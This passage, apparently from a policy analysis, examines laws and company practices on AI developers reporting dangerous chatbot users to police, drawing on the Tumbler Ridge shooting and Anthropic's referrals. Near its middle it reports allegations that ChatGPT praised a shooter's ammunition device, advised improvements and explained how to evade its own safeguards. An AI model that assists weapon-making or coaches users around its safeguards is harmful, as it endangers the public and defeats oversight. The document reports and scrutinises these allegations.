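Article 14 applies to illegal activity of any seriousness, even if there is no harm or imminent danger yet. Chinese criminal law also punishes preparation for a crime, so a user who was researching a weapon in order to kill people might already be breaking the law. But Article 14 applies only if the provider has discovered illegal activity, and the reviewer has discovered only some worrying questions. The Measures do not specify how sure a provider must be. A company that depends on the regulator's goodwill would have an obvious reason to report doubtful cases too.

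Other rules make providers more likely to discover misuse. China's 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", which cover technology that generates text, images and other media, require providers to verify users' identities and to review both what users enter and what the system produces, by technical or manual means. Because of the identity checks, a reviewer in Beijing would be much more likely than one in California to know the subscriber's real name. Chinese providers must also look for misuse as well as report it, while neither section 2258A nor the Digital Services Act imposes a duty to look.

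The duty is dangerous mainly because it is so broad. Illegal activity in China includes some political speech, and the Interim Measures prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image. The same rule can therefore require a provider to report a user for writing a political pamphlet as well as for making a weapon.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the fines for network operators that fail to deal with prohibited information. Draft rules on companion chatbots, published in December 2025, would require a person to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact when a user talks explicitly about suicide.

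The published enforcement record is mainly about products and content. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. In Chongqing, a district office of the regulator warned an AI writing website over prohibited output and suspended its writing function for 15 days. These cases show that regulators punish providers for what their models produce, but they reveal little about how often providers report users under Article 14, how many of those users are dangerous, or what happens to a provider that does not report.

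### The worked case under each law

The table assumes that the reviewer has read the conversations, is worried, and knows of no victim, date or physical materials.

| Law | Who it covers | What triggers it | Duty or permission | The worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Stored Communications Act, 2702(b)(8) | Communication and computing services, probably including chatbots | Good-faith belief in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury | Permission | The developer may tell an American authority if it believes disclosure cannot wait |
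| US: section 2258A | The same kinds of service | Actual knowledge of an apparent child sexual abuse offence | Duty, but only permission for planned offences | Does not apply |
| US: section 230(c)(2) | Online services | Material the company considers objectionable | Protection for restricting it | Protects a refusal and probably a suspension, but not a referral |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of very large models | A critical safety incident, usually with actual harm | Duty | Nothing to report |
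| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Much the same | Duty | Nothing to report |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services, possibly including chatbots | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime that threatens life or safety | Duty | The developer must report if it is a hosting service and suspects that a crime is likely |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Death or other serious harm | Duty | Nothing to report |
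| EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Companies handling personal data | A legal ground, such as a legitimate interest | Permission | The developer may refer this file after weighing the user's rights |
| UK: data protection law | Companies handling personal data | Necessity for preventing or detecting crime | Permission | The developer may refer the file, with no weighing required |
| Canada: federal privacy law | Businesses handling personal information | Suspected link to national security, reasonable grounds to believe in a crime, or an emergency | Permission | The developer may refer the file, most easily on the security ground |
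| China: Interim Measures, Article 14 | Public generative AI services | Discovery that a user is engaged in illegal activity | Duty | The provider must report if it concludes that the user is preparing a crime, and has reason to report even if unsure |

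## What have developers done when the choice was theirs?

Developers have made different choices where the law left the decision to them. OpenAI closed the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 and did not tell the police. In 2026 Anthropic reported at least three users of its chatbot, Claude, who had allegedly typed threats of violence. The police decided that one of them posed no danger.

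### Eight months before the shooting

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. One of the later lawsuits gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning", according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two Canadian ministers, describes several flags that month and a debate among employees about whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI admits that it banned the account and did not alert the police.

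It is disputed whether OpenAI's own investigators wanted to report her. The plaintiffs allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One plaintiff alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ratified it. The phrase means that a plaintiff believes something but may not yet be able to prove it.

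Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

According to Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, OpenAI said it made no report because it had found no credible and imminent plan. They point out that detection and human review had both worked, so the decision depended on where OpenAI had set its threshold. Imminence was a poor test here because the attack was still eight months away. Even a reviewer who could have foreseen the date might have concluded that the threshold was not met.

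Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

The ban had not stopped her from using the same product, and it left OpenAI with two sets of conversations that it did not know came from the same person.

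### A new threshold

On 26 February OpenAI told Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, in a letter that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, and that under the new protocol it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Solomon and other ministers had left an earlier meeting disappointed by the lack of concrete changes, and that the justice minister had threatened legislation.

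This concession means that the same conversations would now lead to the opposite decision, even though no law had changed and OpenAI was not admitting a legal duty. It also makes the company's published test harder to interpret. OpenAI still says that it notifies the police of "imminent and credible" risks, yet it would now report someone whose attack was eight months away. Either its reviewers infer imminence from much weaker signs than before, or they no longer treat it as much of a restriction.

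Cheon and colleagues see a drawback in the change. A looser standard should miss fewer attackers, but it may also lead OpenAI to refer people for what they might do, although their conversations reveal no plan.

In March Solomon also told Altman he wanted OpenAI to reconsider whether the RCMP should see each message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, recounts that the two men had also reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Altman later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

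OpenAI had faced the opposite complaint months earlier. In August 2025 it mentioned in the middle of a long blog post that it might refer users to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Al-Sibai describes the angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. A company that sets its own threshold for reporting can expect criticism from both sides, but it will usually hear from its customers first, because future victims don't know that they will be harmed.

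### What the families claim

Families of seven people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had withdrawn from mediation, and said the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province was also suing by December.

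The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting Van Rootselaar, and those in the April suits also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooting. Negligence requires a legal duty, which knowledge alone does not usually create under the common law. The allegation about the investigators is therefore important. If trained staff concluded that the user was dangerous, the case would satisfy even Justice Mosk's narrow reading of the Tarasoff duty, which required an actual prediction of violence. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a court that OpenAI's relationship with a subscriber resembles a therapist's with a patient, or that ChatGPT's answers made the danger worse.

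OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argues that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and where a court can more easily compel evidence. It also says that local courts and jurors are best placed to judge the questions the shooting raises about the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

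The argument about witnesses is reasonable for the attack. It is weaker for the June 2025 decision, because the people who can explain that decision work for OpenAI, which has its headquarters in California. The company also relies on British Columbia's interest in the case, but the province has chosen to sue in California.

Where the plaintiffs sue could affect the result. British Columbia's courts would have to follow the Supreme Court of Canada's decisions on taverns and their drunk customers, which may suit the plaintiffs better than most American precedents. But Canadian law has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, so a win there could be worth much less.

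OpenAI's list of local institutions also suggests a possible defence on causation. The families have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the killings, which depends partly on what the police and health services already knew about Van Rootselaar. If they knew she was dangerous, OpenAI can argue that one more warning would have changed nothing. The families can reply that a report of recent conversations about gun violence might finally have made somebody act. A court would need the RCMP's records to choose between these accounts.

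### The order to release the conversations

In the first significant ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to let OpenAI keep Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives, for which the two sides must propose a separate arrangement (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)).

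OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing RCMP investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

That finding is relevant to every American referral, but it is narrow. In a dispute about sealing court records, Corley held only that OpenAI had not proved that the Act covers chatbots, not that the Act excludes them. A cautious company will probably keep following the Act's emergency exception until a higher court settles the question.

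Corley also said that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to Van Rootselaar, who had told the chatbot she was a minor with mental health problems. The magazine Mother Jones, quoting unnamed sources, had reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made and later advised her on improving it. It had also reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting round its own safeguards. If the records confirm these reports, OpenAI will look more like someone who helped than a silent bystander, and the plaintiffs would have a claim based on acts as well as one based on an omission.

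### Three users whom Anthropic reported

A 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude early on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had bought a new gun. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company contacted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she told them she used Claude like a diary.

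These details come from the arrest report. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) covered it. The woman faces a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison in Florida. She had not been convicted when the story broke.

The referral was easy to defend because the user had allegedly named a target, said she would attack at once and claimed to have a weapon. The charge is harder to justify if she believed that nobody would read her messages. Cheon and colleagues note that some laws on threats apply only if the writer sent the threat to another person or at least put it where someone could see it. They propose letting the police use a referred conversation to prevent an attack, but requiring a judge's approval before a prosecutor uses it to punish the user for the conversation itself. Without a rule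 like this, a reviewer who only wants an officer to check on someone may set off a prosecution for a serious crime.

Anthropic also reported a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts this and the Florida case as two voluntary referrals within six weeks and complains that Anthropic had published no threshold for either referral.

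On 24 November, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul in South Korea, was annoyed by one of Claude's answers and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Kim (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that Anthropic immediately gave the message and the user's details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced him through his internet address and visited him the day after Brinsa's article appeared, while a special operations unit stood by. They found no explosives. He said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke, and the police concluded that he posed no danger.

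The Korean police were still considering whether words written only to an AI system are punishable, according to Lin and Yang (2026) in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*. The United States faces the same question about private threats to a chatbot, and prosecutors in Florida have already brought a charge.

The Korean case also shows how a developer can route a referral when the user lives abroad. The FBI was an obvious choice because the target was in the United States, and the Stored Communications Act also favours that route. Eight days passed between the message and the visit, which would be fast enough for the biological weapon project in the worked case but far too slow for a man who meant to shoot two colleagues the next morning.

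Two of these three users had threatened Anthropic or its chief executive, and the third had threatened a sheriff's office. A company has selfish reasons to report threats against itself, so these decisions are weak evidence of how it would treat a threat to strangers. All three users had also reportedly said outright what they would do, while the user in the worked case has not threatened anyone.

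### Florida State University

OpenAI denies that it had any warning of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It cannot easily deny having had warning in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had read the conversations and closed the account.

If OpenAI is right about what it knew, a duty to report would not have helped at Florida State, and the remaining questions are whether the company should have looked harder and whether the model should have answered. Florida's authorities have concentrated on the product. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. According to Bond, this was the first lawsuit by a state against the company. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the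 shooting and accuses the company of facilitating it.

### The published policies

Users have to rely on what companies publish to learn when a developer would report them. In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from six American companies and tested them against eight conditions for a justified referral. They derived most of the conditions from three sets of rules on breaking confidentiality to prevent harm: the American health privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for therapists. Some conditions are essential, such as serious danger to life or physical safety and a human decision before any referral. Others, including an imminent threat and an identifiable target, allow narrow exceptions.

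Three of the researchers independently judged each company, and all three agreed on 41 of 48 points. That is good agreement for such vague documents, though the three used the same guidelines. The table gives their findings for the four largest consumer services in the comparison that have attracted the most attention here.

| Company | When it may report a user without a request | Does a person decide? | Who may receive the information |
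|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In its safety notice, an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In its privacy policy, also to protect rights and property or deal with breaches of its terms or the law | Yes, trained staff review the conversation and its context | The police, but not in self-harm cases as of August 2025 |
| Anthropic | To prevent serious harm to any person or to property. Its terms also reserve "sole discretion" | Not stated | Government authorities, the police and others |
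| Google | To protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated, though people may read some chats | Not stated |
| Meta | In situations that include emergencies, fraud, suspicious activity and threats to its property | Not stated | The police, government authorities and others |

OpenAI appears to have the narrowest policy, but only if its safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy, and the company does not say which takes priority. It updated the privacy policy in September, five months after the notice, and left the broad grounds for sharing in place. If the privacy policy takes priority, none of the six companies limits referrals to danger to life or physical safety. The other two, Microsoft and xAI, also have broad grounds, although Microsoft says it passes on only "limited information".

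None of the six companies specifies which facts lead to a referral to the police, and none promises to tell users afterwards that it has reported them. Five do say that they normally notify a user when a government asks for that user's data.

Even a known referral can be hard to match to a published rule. Dellinger explained the Florida case by pointing to an exception in Anthropic's policy for emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". But that exception appears in a policy about government requests, so Cheon and colleagues did not count it as a rule on unprompted referrals. On their reading, Anthropic's only published grounds for such referrals were the much broader ones in the table.

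The failure to say who decides is a more serious gap than it may seem. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, argue that developers struggle to keep their promises of responsible AI partly because executives and system designers share accountability. The dispute over Lehane is about who decides. If OpenAI had published in advance who could approve or block a referral, the families would have less to allege, and the company could more easily disprove a false allegation. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them.

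### The worked case under these policies

A reviewer at Anthropic could fit the worked case into company policy more easily than one at OpenAI. Anthropic's policy covers serious harm to any person, whether or not it is imminent. OpenAI's safety notice requires the harm to be imminent, even if its staff now interpret that word loosely. Anthropic's vaguer policy makes it harder for users to know how it applies to them, but it gives a reviewer more discretion to act on a dangerous project that develops slowly. Neither policy gives the reviewer a duty that a user or victim could easily enforce.

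Cheon and colleagues would probably advise against a referral. When no target or date is known, they allow one only if the conversation shows concrete preparations and a person has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of success. A user's statement that they have bought a gun for an attack could meet that test, but for three weeks of questions about pathogens, which would not, the researchers would have the developer use warnings and account restrictions instead.

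Their test is sensible for guns and knives but less so for biological weapons, because any threat to somebody's life meets its standard for severity, and a possible epidemic then counts for no more than a possible stabbing. Yet the number of people who could die is the best argument for reporting the user in the worked case despite uncertain evidence. An exception for biological weapons could take that number into account, with its own conditions, such as review by a specialist.

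None of the individual threats described above involved a biological weapon. In the biological cases, Anthropic told government authorities about the platform linked to military virus research, while OpenAI reportedly referred none of the hundreds of users it had suspended. These decisions are not directly comparable, because Anthropic had investigated an organised service and OpenAI was dealing with many separate users.

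### Which decisions become public

The public has seen only a tiny, non-random sample of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, so these cases don't show that only Anthropic reports dangerous users. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and hardly anyone outside the company and the police knows what they were about. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, could count only about three such conversations reaching the police since August.

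The public usually learns that a developer stayed silent only when somebody dies. If OpenAI banned a thousand other people for violent conversations in 2025 and none of them hurt anyone, journalists would have had no reason to write about them. Tumbler Ridge shows that a massacre can follow a developer's silence. But to estimate how many lives a duty might save, a legislature would need to know how often banned users go on to attack, which cannot be determined from one case.

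Referrals, by contrast, usually become known through an arrest or a police visit that someone finds absurd. A doorstep conversation that persuades a troubled person to get help produces no court file. Successful referrals are also difficult to recognise. The Korean man was probably harmless, but nobody can know whether the woman in Florida would otherwise have driven to the sheriff's office.

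## Have duties to report worked in other fields?

The few AI referrals that become public cannot show whether a duty to report would save lives. Therapists, banks, internet companies and chemical sellers have worked under such duties for years, so their experience is a better guide. It shows fairly clearly that a duty produces more reports. Few studies have measured whether those reports prevent harm, and the best-known one, on therapists, found more killings in states that imposed a duty.

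### Therapists and homicide

Justice Clark predicted in his Tarasoff dissent that a duty to warn would lead to more violence. American states later adopted such duties at different times, so his prediction can be tested. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates before and after the changes and estimated that a mandatory duty increased them by 5%, or 0.4 killings a year for every 100,000 people. In a state of five million, that would mean about 20 more deaths a year.

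*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) contains an earlier version of the study and describes its method. The homicide figures come from death certificates for 1981 to 2003. The statistical model gives each state its own starting level and trend, removes nationwide changes, and adjusts for factors such as unemployment, police spending and drug use. Edwards treats any remaining change in homicides after a state adopts the duty as the duty's effect.

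In the proposed explanation, therapists learn about the duty because a victim's family could sue them, and they tell patients at the outset that threats may not stay private. Some patients then hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and some therapists turn away patients who seem dangerous. As a result, some violence occurs that treatment might have prevented, and therapists don't hear threats that would have led them to warn someone. Edwards supports this with two surveys. In 1978, a quarter of therapists surveyed said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in 1993, 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards admits that therapists may have exaggerated, since the duty made it easier to sue them.

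The earlier version also includes an estimate of the effect of laws that only permit a therapist to warn, and a separate analysis of homicides by people who were not strangers to the victim. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Type of law | All homicides | Homicides not committed by strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duty | 6% higher (0% to 12% higher) | 13% higher (5% to 22% higher) |
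| Permission only | 0.4% higher (10% lower to 11% higher) | 6% higher (15% lower to 33% higher) |

The larger effect among non-strangers fits the theory, because patients are more likely to name someone they know. When Edwards counted each duty only from its first full year, the estimate for all homicides fell to just under 5%, with a narrower range of about 1% to 9%.

The study cannot establish that permission is safer than a duty, though a legislator might draw that conclusion from the table. The range for permissive laws is so wide that it includes a 5% increase. Edwards had little data on these laws because only six of the eleven places that have them adopted them during the period.

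The result for mandatory duties has survived several checks. Edwards got similar estimates whether courts or legislatures had created the duty. This matters because a legislature might pass a law in response to rising violence, whereas a court usually rules when a suitable lawsuit happens to arrive. The laws also had no consistent effect on car theft, larceny or robbery, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime.

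There are still good reasons for doubt. More than half of the states with mandatory duties adopted them between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murder rates much more in some states than in others. Edwards controlled for crack but acknowledged that good measures of its use are scarce. California, where Tarasoff died, adopted its duty in 1976, before the data begin, so it contributes nothing to the main before-and-after comparison. In the four states where courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty in a suitable case, non-stranger homicides were about 16% lower after the ruling, which the theory does not explain.

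Economists have also become more cautious about this kind of comparison since 2014. If a law's effect changes over time, states that adopted it early are a poor benchmark for states that adopted it later, and the usual method can give a misleading estimate of its average effect.

The size of the effect is also surprising. Edwards cites British research finding that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by about half to raise total homicides by 5%. Edwards replies that the group should include people whom the duty kept out of treatment, which makes the figure less implausible.

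The study is a reason not to assume that a duty to report saves lives. It is hard to apply to the worked case, though, because the harm in the study comes from lost treatment, and a user who asks a model about pathogens is not receiving any. The comparison is closer for someone like the woman in Florida, who told deputies that she used Claude as a diary. If people like her could get help by talking, a duty that led them to stop might cause some of the harm Edwards describes.

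### Banks and suspicious transactions

Marple's proposal that chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports would copy a system that American banks have used for decades. A bank's software raises an alert, an employee examines it, and the bank either closes the alert or files a report. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and police forces and other agencies can search them.

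According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a study by Congress's audit office, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, among other grounds. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can fail in its duty by missing what it should have noticed, much as a therapist can under the Tarasoff majority's rule.

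Banks and other financial firms filed more than 2.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2019, according to GAO. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million for the latest year. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes an industry survey in which banks said each report takes 21.41 hours on average, while FinCEN estimated 1.98. Banks have a reason to give a high figure, but even at FinCEN's estimate, 4.8 million reports would take more than nine million hours a year.

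The share of reports that anyone uses is hard to establish. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks about their work in 2017. The banks examined about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute lobbies for banks, and its measure misses cases in which an officer used a report without contacting the bank. In Europe, banks reported almost a million suspicious transactions in 2014 and the authorities investigated about one in ten, according to a Europol analysis described in Hürriyet Daily News' *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*.

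FinCEN's figures look much better because they start from investigations instead of reports. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the criminal branch of the US Internal Revenue Service had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing, though the filing may have added nothing to the case. By a stricter measure, 11.7% of investigations began with a filing, mostly suspicious-activity reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the system, argues that these reports have become less valuable four years in a row.

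Both sets of figures can be right, since investigators can rely on bank reports in most financial cases and still leave most reports unread. Only a tiny proportion of reports relate to rare and serious threats. That year, 279 subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme appeared in 636 of the 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports. A system for reporting biological threats would probably also produce few relevant reports among many irrelevant ones, although one terrorism case may justify a large number of unused reports. FinCEN does not publish how many attacks the reports prevented.

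Federal law protects a bank and its employees from lawsuits by customers over these reports. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith to be protected. The law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so an innocent person seldom learns of it. Applying both rules to AI developers would remove the reviewer's fear of being sued, but the harmless student in the worked case would have no way to correct a mistake.

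The protection can also weaken a bank's incentive to stop the transactions it reports. BuzzFeed News, which investigated a large leak of these reports, described how banks could flag a suspicious transaction and keep processing it for profit, "all but immunized" from prosecution. An AI developer could similarly refer a user to the police and keep answering the user's questions. A statute could avoid this by protecting the referral but not the continued service.

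The USA PATRIOT Act permits registered financial institutions to share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 had registered by 2025, and over 65,000 suspicious-activity reports that year mentioned information shared in this way. A similar permission for AI developers would help with a problem exposed at Tumbler Ridge, where a banned user returned. Developers could warn each other about a user who had moved from one service to another and share what the user had asked.

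### Online child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse is the area in which technology companies have the most experience of reporting their own users. American law requires them to report it once they know of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 21.3 million reports in 2025, 99% of them from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies reported anything, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total.

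These figures include unusually direct evidence that a duty to report changes what companies do. In the year after Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, reports of trafficking rose by 323% and reports of enticement by 158%. NCMEC attributes the increase in trafficking reports to the new law and thinks the higher number gives a more realistic picture of the crime. Its figures don't show whether the police found more children as a result.

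Reports connected with generative AI rose even faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. But about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI models. NCMEC says these reports contained no information about an offender or victim that anyone could act on. Amazon counted 1,120,171 reports of suspected material that year and only 26,500 of confirmed material. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of NCMEC's reporting line called the volume "really an outlier". According to MediaPost, other companies that scanned their training data made only a handful of reports and gave more detail about where the material came from.

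The standard reporting form adds to the confusion because companies tick its "Generative AI" box for different reasons, according to a researcher at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. A company may tick it because a user tried to make abusive images with a model, or because the company found old photographs of abuse in a training set. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 in 2025 that involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material.

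Many other reports also produce no result, for more ordinary reasons. In 2025, over 10% of company reports lacked the information to show where the offence took place, so NCMEC could not send them to a particular police force. About 77% concerned uploads outside the United States, which other countries' police must pursue. The same pictures also circulate for years. Fewer than half of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique.

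NCMEC sorts the reports before the police see them. It puts those with user details, images and a possible location in one category, and those with too little information or widely shared images in another. The two totals add up to more than the number of reports it received, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable percentage for either category. NCMEC also identified more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, and escalated them to law enforcement.

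Police then have to sort the reports they receive. In 2024 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police officers, company staff and NCMEC employees. They found that officers were overwhelmed and often could not tell which reports to pursue first. Two reports might each describe a person uploading a single illegal image, and only an investigation would reveal that one of the uploaders was abusing a child. American courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that no company employee has viewed, so a company can delay an investigation if its report doesn't say whether an employee viewed the file.

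These problems would be worse in the worked case. An abusive image is usually illegal whoever holds it, so an officer who receives a report of one knows that a crime has probably taken place. By contrast, three weeks of questions about pathogens are legal for almost everyone who might ask them. But if a developer's staff read the file before referring it and explain what they found, their report can be more useful to the police than most of those NCMEC receives.

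### Explosives and synthetic DNA

Sellers of dangerous materials have a problem much closer to the reviewer's. Their products have many legitimate uses, nearly all of their customers are harmless, and they have to judge a customer's purpose before anyone has been hurt.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers chemicals that people can use to make explosives. It bars the general public from buying the most dangerous ones above certain concentrations, unless a member state runs a licensing system. Professional buyers must prove their identity and state the intended use, and the seller must check that this use fits the buyer's trade.

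A seller must report a transaction if, considering all relevant factors, there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the customer intends to make explosives illegally. The regulation lists warning signs, such as a customer who seems unclear about the intended use, cannot explain it plausibly, wants unusual quantities or combinations, refuses to prove their identity, or insists on an odd method of payment.

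The seller must report to a national contact point within 24 hours of considering the transaction suspicious, giving the reasons for suspicion and, if possible, the customer's identity. Contact points must be available day and night. The duty covers attempted purchases and also applies to online marketplaces. Businesses must also have proportionate procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, so the regulation imposes a modest duty to look, which American law on child abuse material does not impose.

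Under the European rule, the seller "may refuse" a suspicious transaction but "shall report" it. An American AI developer is usually in the reverse position, refusing the request as a matter of policy and deciding for itself whether to tell anyone. The European reporting duty addresses the risk that a refused customer will try another shop, just as a banned user can open another account.

Under a similar rule, the reviewer in the worked case would have a clear next step, asking the user what the questions are for. A student who named a supervisor and a laboratory would have given a plausible explanation. A confused answer or a refusal to answer would be one of the warning signs, and the reviewer would probably have to report within a day. The 24 hours begin only when the seller considers the transaction suspicious, so an undecided reviewer would have time to ask but would also be tempted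 to stay undecided.

The comparison has limits. A shop assistant can check whether a product is on a legal list, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous questions. People also ask about many things they never intend to obtain, whereas someone who tries to buy a chemical has taken a practical step towards using it.

Most of the evidence of results comes from an earlier EU regulation, from 2013, which also required sellers to report. The European Commission reported that every member state had set up a contact point by January 2017. According to a European Parliament summary of the Commission's review, fewer of the chemicals were on the market, businesses had suffered no significant disruption, and member states had received more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. Reports may have increased because sellers had become more alert or because more people were trying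 to buy the chemicals. In either case, the increase does not measure how many of the suspicious customers were dangerous.

The earlier regulation did not stop people from making bombs either. When the European Commission proposed the present rules, it acknowledged in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) that people were still using these chemicals in homemade explosives. A later Commission report lists attacks with such explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. All of them came before the current regulation began to apply in 2021, so they count only against the old rules. In June 2020 the Commission adopted a programme for collecting data on the new regulation's results. Those data would be most useful if they included what the police found when they followed up a report.

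Suppliers of synthetic DNA are even closer to the worked case, because they handle biological materials. Laboratories order custom DNA for ordinary research, and many suppliers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Voluntary US government guidance from 2023 recommends that suppliers contact the FBI if they cannot resolve their concerns about an order. A 2024 White House framework went further by directing federally funded researchers to suppliers that screen orders and report suspicious ones, but an executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU.

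A DNA supplier has some advantages over the reviewer. It knows exactly what the customer is ordering, has a delivery address, and can hold the order until the customer's institution confirms the project. But if its competitors ask no questions, it has a commercial reason to ask few, which is an argument for a rule that binds every supplier. Suppliers publish very little about how many orders they report or what the authorities find, so there is not yet good evidence from this system that reporting works.

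A duty to report might be worth having even if each report is weak. The developer sees questions, the DNA supplier sees an order, and a chemical seller may see a purchase. None of these would prove much alone, but an authority that received all three about the same person would have good reason to investigate. The authority can't make that connection if the developer keeps its suspicions to itself.

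### When reporting duties help

Researchers have not tested different versions of a duty to report against each other in any of these fields, so conclusions about how to design one are tentative. The systems that seem to work best have a trigger for reporting that people can recognise, a recipient able to act on the reports, and feedback to those who make them.

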